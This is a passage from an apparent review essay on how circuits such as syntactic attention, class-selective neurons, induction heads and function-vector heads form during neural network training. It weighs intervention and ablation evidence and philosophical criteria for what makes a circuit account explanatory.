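They measured grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67 tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. In one pair, the model should give "These patients do respect themselves" a higher probability than "These patients do respect himself". Guessing would score 0.5. They dated the rise of each measure by its sharpest upward bend, the step t at which

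[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, where f is the score and Δ a fixed number of steps. The abrupt rises in attention and then in grammar remained when the researchers used continuous scores, and when they plotted progress against the distance the weights had moved instead of the number of steps.

To change the pattern's formation, they trained on

prediction loss + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs),

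where γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives the pair in one direction, plus the largest in the other. A positive λ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. Each condition had three seeds. The table also includes GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which they trained the models further before testing:

| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | GLUE | Grammar | Loss, 300,000 steps | GLUE | Grammar |
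|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Suppression lowered the grammar score by 7 points at 100,000 steps and by 13 at 300,000, with standard errors of up to 5 points. The 13-point drop is about half of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing. The effect is substantial, but Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. The suppressed models still handled some grammar, and the researchers themselves say that models eventually represent part of it in other ways.

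The table suggests that the penalty harmed grammar specifically, rather than making BERT worse at everything. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models had almost the same loss (1.76) and GLUE score (0.73) as the ordinary models had after 100,000 steps (1.77 and 0.74), but they scored 0.62 on grammar, against the ordinary models' 0.74. The promoted models had the worst loss of all but normal grammar scores, so a poor loss doesn't always mean poor grammar.

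Promoting the pattern improved the loss early in training but harmed it later, and did not clearly improve grammar. In these runs, grammar scores began to rise faster while the pattern was still growing, so the pattern may only need to reach a certain threshold. If all 25 finished BERT models were above this threshold, that would explain why the strength of the pattern did not correlate with their grammar scores.

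Temporary suppression had more complicated effects. Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps made the pattern appear earlier and more strongly, and slightly improved the loss at 100,000 steps, although this benefit was gone by 300,000. If the penalty stayed on, the loss began to drop at around step 6,000, apparently because the models were learning to use more distant context. Lifting the penalty during this drop produced the worst models. Models released after the drop never developed the usual burst of syntactic attention, but their loss, GLUE and grammar scores suffered only limited damage, which is further evidence that the pattern is not strictly necessary.

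Because the pattern was suppressed permanently, the models lacked it both while they were learning and when they were tested. They may therefore have needed it to learn grammar, to use grammar, or both. Switching the penalty on only after grammar scores had risen would help separate these possibilities.

### Neurons that mattered only early

Researchers have made that comparison for class-selective neurons in image classifiers. If a neuron's average response is m to its favourite class and r to the rest, its selectivity is

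(m − r)/(m + r).

Average responses of 3 and 1, for example, give a selectivity of 0.5.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss that raised or lowered average selectivity throughout training, with 20 seeds per setting. In a ResNet18 trained on small photographs in 200 classes, lowering selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Lowering it to 0.12 left accuracy no different from normal. In a smaller network on an easier dataset, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only two percentage points of accuracy. Increasing selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting they tried. These networks evidently did not need most of the selectivity they normally learn.

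Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn class selectivity. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. In the network's early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply within the first epoch, then fell over the next few. Ablating the most selective neurons did proportionally more harm in the early epochs than later, though one of the three groups of layers did not clearly show this. Ablating random neurons in the same layers was more harmful at every epoch, so the ablations show that selective neurons became less important during training, but not that they were ever especially important.

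The more informative experiment applied the same strong penalty on selectivity starting at different points in training. Networks penalised from the beginning performed much worse and had not recovered after 60 epochs with the penalty still on. Networks penalised from epoch 1 or later did almost as well as normal. These late starters serve as a control, ruling out the possibility that the penalty does the same harm whenever it is active.

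The evidence less clearly supports Ranadive and colleagues' conclusion that the early burst of selectivity is essential. When they removed the penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by epoch 20, so missing the burst delayed learning but did lasting harm only if the penalty stayed. Early training may also be easy to disrupt in general. Barez and colleagues cite work in which degrading the data early in training caused permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. Raising selectivity in the first epochs also harmed the network, which could mean that it needs a particular amount of selectivity or that it tolerates little interference of any kind. Applying an equally strong but unrelated penalty in the first epoch would help distinguish these explanations.

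The two studies seem to disagree, because Leavitt and Morcos also applied their penalty from the start and saw little harm. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the strength of the penalty. In ResNet-50, the penalty strength that gave Leavitt and Morcos their best accuracy made little difference, and the serious harm appeared at ten times that strength or more.

Biderman and colleagues call selectivity a side effect of training. This fairly describes its role in the finished network but understates the evidence that it helps at the start of training. Someone who ablated the selective neurons only at the last checkpoint would have concluded that they never mattered.

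### Side effects

An intervention on a circuit rarely changes only that circuit. Grammatically linked words tend to be close together, and the suppressed BERT models paid less attention to nearby words in general. Perhaps BERT needs attention to nearby words to learn grammar, and this attention only incidentally matches grammatical relations.

Chen and colleagues reply that they targeted syntactic structure as narrowly as they could, and that grammar scores always rose after the pattern did, however they shifted its timing. They accept that the real cause could be something closely associated with the pattern. The shifts in timing are good evidence against a common cause that leaves grammar to develop on its own schedule. They do not rule out local attention as the real cause, because the penalty suppresses both local attention and the pattern, and removing it releases both at once. A better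 test would apply an equal penalty to attention between unrelated words the same distance apart, but Chen and colleagues do not report one.

Whether Ranadive and colleagues raised or lowered selectivity, their networks predicted a few classes too often early in training. This side effect, rather than the change in selectivity itself, may have caused the harm.

The effects of removing training data can be just as hard to control. Barez and colleagues describe a study in which deleting some personal information from the training text made a model memorise more of the personal information that remained. Similarly, removing the examples that lead a circuit to form could change how the network learns from the remaining data.

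Researchers can check some side effects directly. When Leavitt and Morcos raised selectivity in one network, many of its neurons stopped responding to anything, which could itself have lowered accuracy. They repeated the experiment with a type of neuron that cannot stop responding in this way, and accuracy still collapsed.

### Compensation

A blocked circuit may look unimportant because other components compensate for it. This happens even in finished networks. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which removing class-selective neurons lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, often leaving overall accuracy unchanged. If the circuit is blocked during training, further training can also produce a replacement.

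If an event still occurs with M blocked, M may have been irrelevant or something else may have replaced it. To help tell these apart, researchers can ablate M just after the event in an ordinary run. If that removes the new ability, the ability depended on M in that run, and something else must have produced it in the blocked runs. Researchers can then look for the replacement and block that as well.

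Compensation is less of a problem for positive results, because a replacement would normally make M's effect look smaller. But the replacement can also hurt performance. BERT models that had begun to rely on distant context did not later develop syntactic attention normally, so some of their poor performance may have come from what they learned instead.

The structure may also survive in a form that the measurement misses. A network penalized for selectivity in single neurons could spread the same selectivity over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations in each layer and found that these also generally became less selective as the penalty increased. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations remained almost as selective as before.

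### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims a circuit caused a training event should include:

- several seeds per condition, and unaltered copies from the same checkpoint to show how far the event moves by chance
- a check that the intervention changed M as intended, including a search for M in other heads or combinations of neurons
- an equally strong intervention on something similar but irrelevant, at the same point in training
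- the same intervention after the event, to separate what the network needs for learning from what it needs for performance
- several strengths and delays, in both directions where possible, with a prediction made in advance of how far Y should move
- comparisons at equal loss as well as at equal steps, and tests of abilities that M should not affect
- ablation of M at checkpoints around the event in unaltered runs, using replacement values from other inputs as well as zeros
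- a search for components that grew in M's place.

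## Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning improves sharply early in the training of language models, and induction heads, which are attention heads that continue patterns, form during the same period. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that these heads cause the improvement and may account for most in-context learning even in large models. Researchers have tested this claim more than any other of its kind. The evidence is much stronger for some versions of it than for others, partly because "in-context learning" can mean either better predictions late in a passage or learning a new task from a few examples.

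### The two-head circuit

Suppose a text begins A B C A B, where each letter is a token. An induction circuit predicts C, because C followed B last time. At every position, an attention head computes a query and a key, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the current query. The circuit uses two such heads:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward. The position that holds C now also contains the information that B came just before.
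2. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second B matches any key containing "B came just before". The key at C fits, so the head attends to C.
3. The induction head copies C to the output, which raises C's logit.

An ordinary one-layer model can't do this, because the key at C would contain no information about B. The rule works for any tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in the training text, so the circuit is not a stored table of token pairs.

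Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a random sequence repeated twice. The head must attend from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first copy, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. The head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it pays to those following tokens. The definition doesn't specify how the head finds them. In GPT-2, for instance, they saw signs of a different method, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

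### Six arguments from 2022

The case rests on the training curves described earlier and on more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. Olsson and colleagues rated the strength of each argument themselves. These are their ratings for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, measured by the in-context learning score:

| Argument | Small attention-only models | Large models |
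|---|---|---|
| The heads and the score rise in the same window | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture moves both together | Medium | Weak |
| Ablating the heads lowers the score | Strong | No data |
| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | Not rated | Plausibility only |
| The known mechanism should improve later predictions | Weak | Not rated |
| Large models resemble small ones on every measure | Not rated | Analogy only |

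More than 75 per cent of the final score appears during the window. But the larger models had few checkpoints, so a match in timing is less surprising than it looks. There could also be a common cause. During the window, a model may learn to pass information from one layer's heads to the next, which would make induction heads and many other circuits possible. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) counts against a vaguer version of this idea, that attention as a whole reorganises at once. In models with about a billion weights, induction heads formed and heavy attention to the first token grew at token counts that differed by a factor of 10 to 20.

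The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads destroyed almost all in-context learning, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In small models with MLP layers, the result is harder to interpret because removing a head also disturbs the MLP layers that use its output. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their full-scale models.

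The evidence for large models came partly from examples. Three heads in a 13-billion-weight model met the definition of an induction head on random tokens and also did something useful on ordinary or structured text. One copied literally, one attended to the matching word in another language, and one matched categories. The third was tested on lines such as "March fish: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. About 65 per cent of its attention went to earlier lines with the same kind of pairing. These heads show that a copying head can do more than copy, but three selected heads can't show how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such behaviour. The translation head also had a copying score of only 0.20, against 0.89 for the literal copier.

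### Smeared keys

To move the event, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head no longer needed help from an earlier layer. Each head mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1),

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. In A B C A B, suppose that s is 0.3, and that the query at the second B scores 1 against the original key for B and 0 against the others. The first B then scores 0.3, but C scores 0.7, because most of its new key comes from the B before it. The head attends mainly to C, without a previous-token head.

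One-layer models with smeared keys acquired the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Learning to pass information between layers cannot explain the gain in the one-layer models. But smeared keys help with any computation that uses the preceding token, not only induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and they note that the change matters less in larger models.

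The claim that induction heads produce in-context learning is well established for small attention-only models. The heads form as the in-context learning score rises, ablating them removes the score throughout training, and making the circuit easier to build makes both changes happen earlier. The main weakness is that each model had only one training run.

### Why gradual parts produce a sudden change

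In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the circuit appears so abruptly. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of two labelled images followed by an unlabelled image from the same class as one of them. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to find the matching image and copy its label. For a long time it did no better than choosing between the two labels at random, with a loss of ln 2 (about 0.69). The loss then fell quickly and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent.

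Their method, clamping, overwrites chosen activations at every step of training with the values that a finished part of the circuit would produce. The rest of the network then learns as if that part had been there from the start:

| Part supplied from the start | Training loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
| The previous-token head's attention | Much the same |
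| The whole previous-token head | Plateau, then a sharper fall of about 75,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and the matching of queries to keys | Smooth decline with no plateau |
| Copying of the label to the output | Short plateau, then a fall of about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token head and copying | Close to a smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label. Earlier researchers had mostly treated copying as easy. The network learns each part smoothly when the other two are in place, but none is much use alone.

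Their toy model extends the mutual reinforcement of two-layer linear networks to three factors. In a version with one number per part, the output is a × b × c and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². If all three start at 0.1, gradient descent gives these times, in arbitrary units:

| Factors clamped at 1 | Product reaches 10% | Product reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| One | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Two | 0 | 2.2 |

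When no factors are clamped, the product stays below a tenth of its final value for four fifths of this time. When two are clamped, the third rises fastest at the start, so there is no plateau.

Clamping also separated two causes of delay. Adding image classes and adding labels both postponed the sudden fall in loss. When Singh and colleagues clamped the other parts, they found that more classes slowed matching but not copying, and more labels did the opposite. This is better evidence about why the loss falls when it does, and why it falls so fast, than any ablation of a finished network. However, the network could solve this task only by induction, whereas language offers many other ways to reduce the loss.

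The experiments also show that removing heads one at a time can give a misleading picture of their importance. Several second-layer heads became induction heads. Removing the strongest reduced accuracy by about 1 per cent, and removing any other had almost no effect. But the strongest head scored 98 per cent on its own, and so did the other heads together without it. When the researchers allowed only one second-layer head to operate during training, the network still learned the task, though more slowly, whichever head they chose. Any second-layer head can therefore become the induction head the network needs, and having several speeds up learning.

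### From 19 quantities to three

Singh and colleagues found their three parts by experiment, while *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar account from the task. Its simplified two-layer transformer reads a list of item–label pairs and must then give the label of a repeated item. The model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels. For D = 64, that is 114,688 weights, but the paper proves that 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training, whatever the value of D.

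The proof uses symmetry. The items are random vectors with no preferred direction, so rotating all of them leaves the data distribution unchanged. The average gradient must therefore stay the same under the rotation. Very few weight patterns have this property, mainly multiples of the identity matrix, which only rescale a vector. Weights that start at zero fit these patterns, and every update keeps them that way.

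Only three of the 19 numbers became large during training. The first makes each label attend to the item before it, the second makes the repeated item attend to the label whose item matches, and the third sends that label to the output. These correspond closely to the three parts that Singh and colleagues had isolated. When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the loss followed almost the same course and fell slightly earlier, so the other 16 did not help the circuit to form.

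They also prove, for the three-number version, that the numbers always grow in the same order and that the total time increases with the square of the context length. Doubling the length of a long list should therefore make the circuit take about four times as long to appear. Few accounts of a training event cover both the parts and the timing in such detail, but this one depends on strong assumptions: zero starting weights, gradients averaged over all possible data, and inputs with far more symmetry than text has.

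### A formula for the date

In language models, Aoyama and colleagues found a simple formula for when induction heads begin to form. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context length in tokens, the number of updates is

U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62), with T = e^13.26, or about 570,000.

Multiplying by B × C gives the number of tokens:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates before the heads form | Tokens |
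|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. The formula holds for models of 50 million to 7 billion weights. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, partly because both necessarily grow with the number of tokens in each update, which varied from about 500 to 2 million.

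Here a longer context means fewer updates, which seems to contradict the result of Muşat and colleagues. The likely reason is that a longer list in their artificial task adds more wrong places to attend to while still providing only one prediction to learn from, whereas a longer passage of ordinary text provides more predictions and more repeated word pairs.

Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately by selecting passages with more or fewer repeated pairs. More repetition made induction heads' scores rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. No induction heads formed when there was too little repetition.

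The formula gives a behavioural explanation of an internal event. It uses only training settings to explain the formation of a circuit that researchers can detect only by examining attention. It meets Woodward's criterion fairly well, because when Aoyama and colleagues changed the batch size and context length, the heads formed at a different point in training. But it doesn't explain why its exponents have the values they do, or show that the heads affect the loss. The model became better at recalling repeated pairs at nearly the same time as the heads' scores rose, so someone could fit a similar formula to the recall curve without knowing that induction heads exist. Explaining the improvement in in-context learning would require separate evidence that the heads produce it.

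### Changing the training text

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tried to supply that evidence by changing the training data. They estimated how much each training passage had strengthened particular induction heads, using gradients for those heads' weights alone. The most influential passages were repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. They then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million weights, either ignoring up to 10 per cent of the passages or repeating them.

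Ignoring the influential passages delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those passages made the heads form sooner. The same changes to randomly chosen passages had little effect. The heads eventually reached similar strength in all conditions, and their scores still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the passages, so no small set of passages is necessary.

In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan call this direct causal evidence for the link, but that is too strong. They changed the text, and repetitive text could improve the heads and in-context learning separately. To rule that out, they would need to hold the text fixed and block the heads.

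### Copying in larger models

Outside toy networks, the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning is strongest for literal copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measured how much models gain from having seen the same block of random tokens earlier in the prompt. Five heads that met the usual behavioural test for induction accounted for only 60.8 per cent of the gain. Ablating the whole group of closely connected heads to which these five belonged removed virtually all of it, even though ablating the other members one at a time had almost no effect.

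The result held in six models, from GPT-2 small to a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, the group could include more than half the heads in a layer, so it describes a circuit only loosely. However, the paper used control groups of the same size.

Redundancy of this kind may explain some weaker results. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) ablated only the top induction head in each of eight small models. This significantly impaired copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was much less clear in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did comparable or greater damage, so copying depends on more than heads.

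In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of copying. Token-level induction heads copy one token at a time, as in the A B C example. Concept-level induction heads copy whole words or phrases by meaning, and models depend on them for tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers ablated the token-level heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Models therefore need the three-step circuit for verbatim copying, but a different set of heads handles some of the abstract behaviour that Olsson and colleagues had hoped this circuit would explain.

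### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

The other meaning of in-context learning is few-shot learning. For the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which an induction head cannot copy because it is not in the prompt.

Function-vector heads offer another explanation. They write a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital", which later layers can apply to a new input. Researchers identify these heads by patching:

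1. Average a head's output over many prompts for the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts for that task, so that the examples no longer show what to do.
3. Insert the average output and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2 per cent of heads by each score barely overlapped, and in seven models they did not overlap at all. But the scores were correlated. Function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly by function-vector score.

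This correlation could mislead anyone who ablates heads by induction score alone. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top function-vector heads in place when they removed induction heads, and kept the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it severely. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

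The pattern reversed for the in-context learning score. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads lowered the score more than removing function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as the models grew. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 results therefore comes from using "in-context learning" to refer to two different abilities.

These ablations were done on finished models. During the training of seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards. Many eventual function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which later declined, but no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction might be a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. They also consider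 that these heads may do both jobs, and that their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They propose removing induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came close to that experiment. They trained models with a billion weights on ordinary text but left out the loss wherever the correct token completed a pair that had already appeared in the passage. If "Privet Drive" occurs twice, the loss omits the second "Drive". This removed 31.7 per cent of the tokens from the loss. They called the method HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once.

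The HAPAX models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and at the end of training they were 66 per cent less accurate than normal at repeating random sequences. A control run showed that the reduced amount of training signal was not the cause. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model repeated 93.7 per cent of random tokens correctly, compared with 93.5 per cent for a model with the same number of tokens left out at random and 13.3 per cent for the HAPAX model.

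The sudden rise in the in-context learning score also disappeared. On positions where copying could not help, the ordinary and HAPAX models both improved gradually. This is strong evidence that the sudden rise happens because the model learns to copy. The result alone doesn't show that induction heads are the cause, because the method removes the reward for copying by any mechanism. The ablation studies link the rise to induction heads.

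Few-shot learning survived. The researchers used 34 tasks whose answers a model has to produce rather than find in the prompt, although in some of them the right answer could happen to appear among the examples. They therefore also tested the models on prompts from which they had excluded it:

| Prompt | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

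On the second kind of prompt, the ability appeared at about the same time in both models. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and remained important for these tasks. This kind of few-shot learning evidently does not require the usual burst of induction heads.

The HAPAX model's lead on the second kind of prompt is less informative, because a model that repeats less has an advantage whenever the examples don't contain the answer. The loss still counted where a pair could have repeated but did not, so training penalized wrong copying and never rewarded correct copying. Şahin and colleagues note that the model became less likely to repeat ordinary text as training went on.

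It is also possible that few-shot learning needs some induction ability but less than models normally acquire, since the HAPAX model kept about a third of the usual copying accuracy. A stricter version, which also ignored near-repetitions, cut copying by 89 per cent. When the answer was excluded, it still beat the ordinary model on 16 of the 26 tasks that showed a significant difference, but with standard prompts it did so on only 7 of 24. This version left out more than half of all tokens, so it may have done worse because it had less training. The main comparison used one seed per condition, with two further seeds on different hardware.

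### Induction heads that are not load-bearing

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried the opposite intervention, encouraging induction. They began by placing a snippet of 20 random tokens, followed by the same 20 tokens, before half of the training passages, then gradually reduced the share to zero. They compared this with training on ordinary text alone, using the same amount of compute, in models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights with three seeds each.

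In the two smaller models, strong induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier than usual, and in slightly greater numbers. Few-shot performance stayed about the same. On standard benchmarks, for example, the 0.5-billion-weight model scored 23.9 with the snippets and 23.6 without. The one-billion-weight model trained on ordinary text did clearly better than its counterpart with the snippets on simple function tasks, such as choosing an item from a list.

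Sabry and Belz say that the snippets reliably increased induction activity, but their layer-by-layer scores support this only for the smaller models. At a billion weights, the model trained on ordinary text had more heads with positive induction scores than the model trained with snippets (12 against 6), and higher early peaks. Since the snippets hadn't increased induction at this size, the ordinary model's better performance on the function tasks doesn't show that extra induction is useless.

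They also ablated the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, with at least one head per layer, and compared this with removing equally many random heads. The figures give the relative change in accuracy on the function tasks:

| Model size | Ordinary text: induction heads | Ordinary text: random heads | With snippets: induction heads | With snippets: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
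| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every model size, performance depended more on the top induction heads when the model was trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz conclude that training can make a circuit visible without making the model depend on it. The snippets may have led the model to develop many interchangeable copying heads, so that removing the best ones did less harm. However, the 17 per cent gain from removing random heads in the smallest model suggests considerable noise. Sabry and Belz also chose heads by induction score alone, so some of the damage may come from removing heads that also represent the task, a problem Yin and Steinhardt had tried to avoid.

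The snippets also made all three models worse at predicting ordinary text. Because the training budget was fixed, the snippets displaced some natural text, which could explain some of the missing few-shot improvement.

### Ablations in 2026

In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of heads in newly trained models, the largest a 36-layer transformer with 3 billion weights. They used the same precaution against overlap. In the ordinary model, removing function-vector heads again harmed few-shot performance more, and removing induction heads harmed the in-context learning score more.

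They also tested two models that reuse layers. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers, and the other applied the same block twice. Function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot learning, but removing a larger share of the induction heads hurt few-shot performance more than it did in the ordinary model. In the grown model, 10 of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads that formed before the first duplication.

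How much few-shot learning depends on induction heads therefore varies with both a model's size and how it gets its depth. For ordinary models of about 1 to 7 billion weights, the evidence favours function-vector heads as the main mechanism, but it doesn't settle whether those heads need an earlier stage of weaker induction. Clamping induction heads off for the first 16,000 steps, while leaving the loss function unchanged, would test this more directly than HAPAX.

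## When a circuit account adds explanatory value

Batch size and context length are enough to predict roughly when induction heads will form, so someone who only wants to know the timing can ignore how the heads work. But we can't use them to predict what would happen if the heads could not form while the settings and the text stayed the same.

A circuit account adds explanatory value if it lets researchers correctly answer a what-if question about a training event that they could not answer correctly with the best behavioural or whole-network account. That rival account should be based on the same data and a similar amount of work, because almost any description of a network's internals looks informative next to a bare training curve. The value also depends on the question, so a circuit may explain much of an event's speed without explaining when it happens.

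A circuit account can help researchers discover an explanation without being part of it. For example, researchers test copying on random tokens partly because they know about induction heads, but anyone can then run the test without looking inside the model, so the test and its results belong to a behavioural account.

### Choosing the level of detail

A correct circuit account can still contain the wrong amount of detail. Philosophers discuss this as proportionality. In *Mental Causation* (1992), Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the triangle's being red explains the peck better than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a crimson one too. Saying that the triangle is coloured would be too general, because the pigeon would have ignored a blue one. James Woodward (2010) connects proportionality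 to what-if questions. A well-chosen description of a cause distinguishes the cases in which the effect would differ and leaves out differences that would not change the effect.

Attention heads raise the same problem. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer network learned its task whichever second-layer head they left switched on. The proportional cause of the drop in loss is therefore that some second-layer head learned to match and copy. "Head 3 became an induction head" is too specific an explanation, and "the second layer changed" is too general. Biderman and colleagues criticise claims of the form "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" for a similar reason. They cite work by Rivière and Trott in which the heads that contributed most to distinguishing a word's senses were not even in the same layer across seeds. Proportionality depends on the effect being explained,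 though, and someone who wants to ablate the head needs its number.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's notion of program explanation (1990) helps to show what a behavioural account adds when a circuit produces the behaviour. In one of their examples, a closed flask cracks as the water in it boils. A particular molecule broke the glass, but the temperature ensured that some molecule would. Repetition in the training text similarly ensures that some heads will learn to copy, which implies that copying would also have emerged with another seed. A record of which heads learned to copy would lack this information. But we can't learn from the repetition alone what would have happened if researchers had blocked every head that could copy.

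A highly simplified model can also explain, provided someone shows why the details it omits don't matter. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue this in *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014). One of their examples is a simulation in which particles hopping around a grid reproduce the flow of real fluids. The product of three factors that mimics the sudden formation of induction heads is a comparable model, and by their standard, the resemblance between its curve and a transformer's isn't enough to make it an explanation. Muşat and colleagues came closer to meeting the standard, because they used a symmetry argument to prove that 19 numbers fully describe how the weights of their simplified transformer change during training.

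In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that an explanation should include the details that make a difference to the phenomenon. They reject the criticism that supporters of mechanistic explanation want as much detail as possible. On their view, researchers must state the phenomenon as a contrast before they can identify the relevant details. For example, explaining why the loss fell at step 4,000 rather than step 7,000 may require the history of one component, while explaining why it fell over 400 steps rather than 4,000 may require an account of how two components reinforce each other. A paper that maps every connection in a circuit without stating a contrast may explain less than a one-line formula does.

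### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask how to choose between two explanations that both seem to work. They collect properties that tend to indicate truth, which they call explanatory virtues, and give formulas for most of them. An explanation E is accurate if it makes the existing observations probable. It is fruitful if it also makes probable the observations that nobody had when they devised it. Co-explanation measures how well E ties observations together:

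co-explanation = ln [P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)].

Suppose two accounts both give a checkpoint a 50 per cent chance of being able to copy random tokens and a 50 per cent chance of having a high in-context learning score. One account treats these as unrelated, so the chance of both is 25 per cent. The other attributes both to the same heads and puts the chance of both at 50 per cent. If the checkpoint turns out to have both, co-explanation is zero for the first account and ln 2, or about 0.69, for the second. An account that attributed both to repetition in the text would also score 0.69, so co-explanation does not favour an account just because it involves circuits.

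An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity.

Circuit accounts are vulnerable to ad hoc additions because researchers can explain away almost any failed ablation by saying that another head compensated. If complexity is measured in bits and log-probability in base 2, an addition that takes ten bits to state must make the observations more than 1,024 times as probable to justify its added complexity. Researchers may meet that threshold by finding the compensating heads and ablating them, but not by merely suggesting that such heads exist.

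Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues for choosing between explanations. Simplicity will often favour an external law. For example, the formula for when induction heads form has three fitted numbers, while even a short description of the circuit has to list several components and connections. The longer circuit description is justified only if it explains observations that the formula doesn't, such as the effects of ablation. Few accounts of training events state probabilities, so for now the formulas for these virtues are more useful for finding gaps in an explanation than for scoring it.

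### Runs with equal curves

One argument for circuit accounts starts from runs that look identical from outside:

1. Two runs can have the same loss and accuracy at every checkpoint.
2. The two networks can nevertheless contain different circuits.
3. The difference affects what would happen next, for example on new inputs or in further training.
4. An account that identifies the circuits therefore answers questions that the curves leave open.

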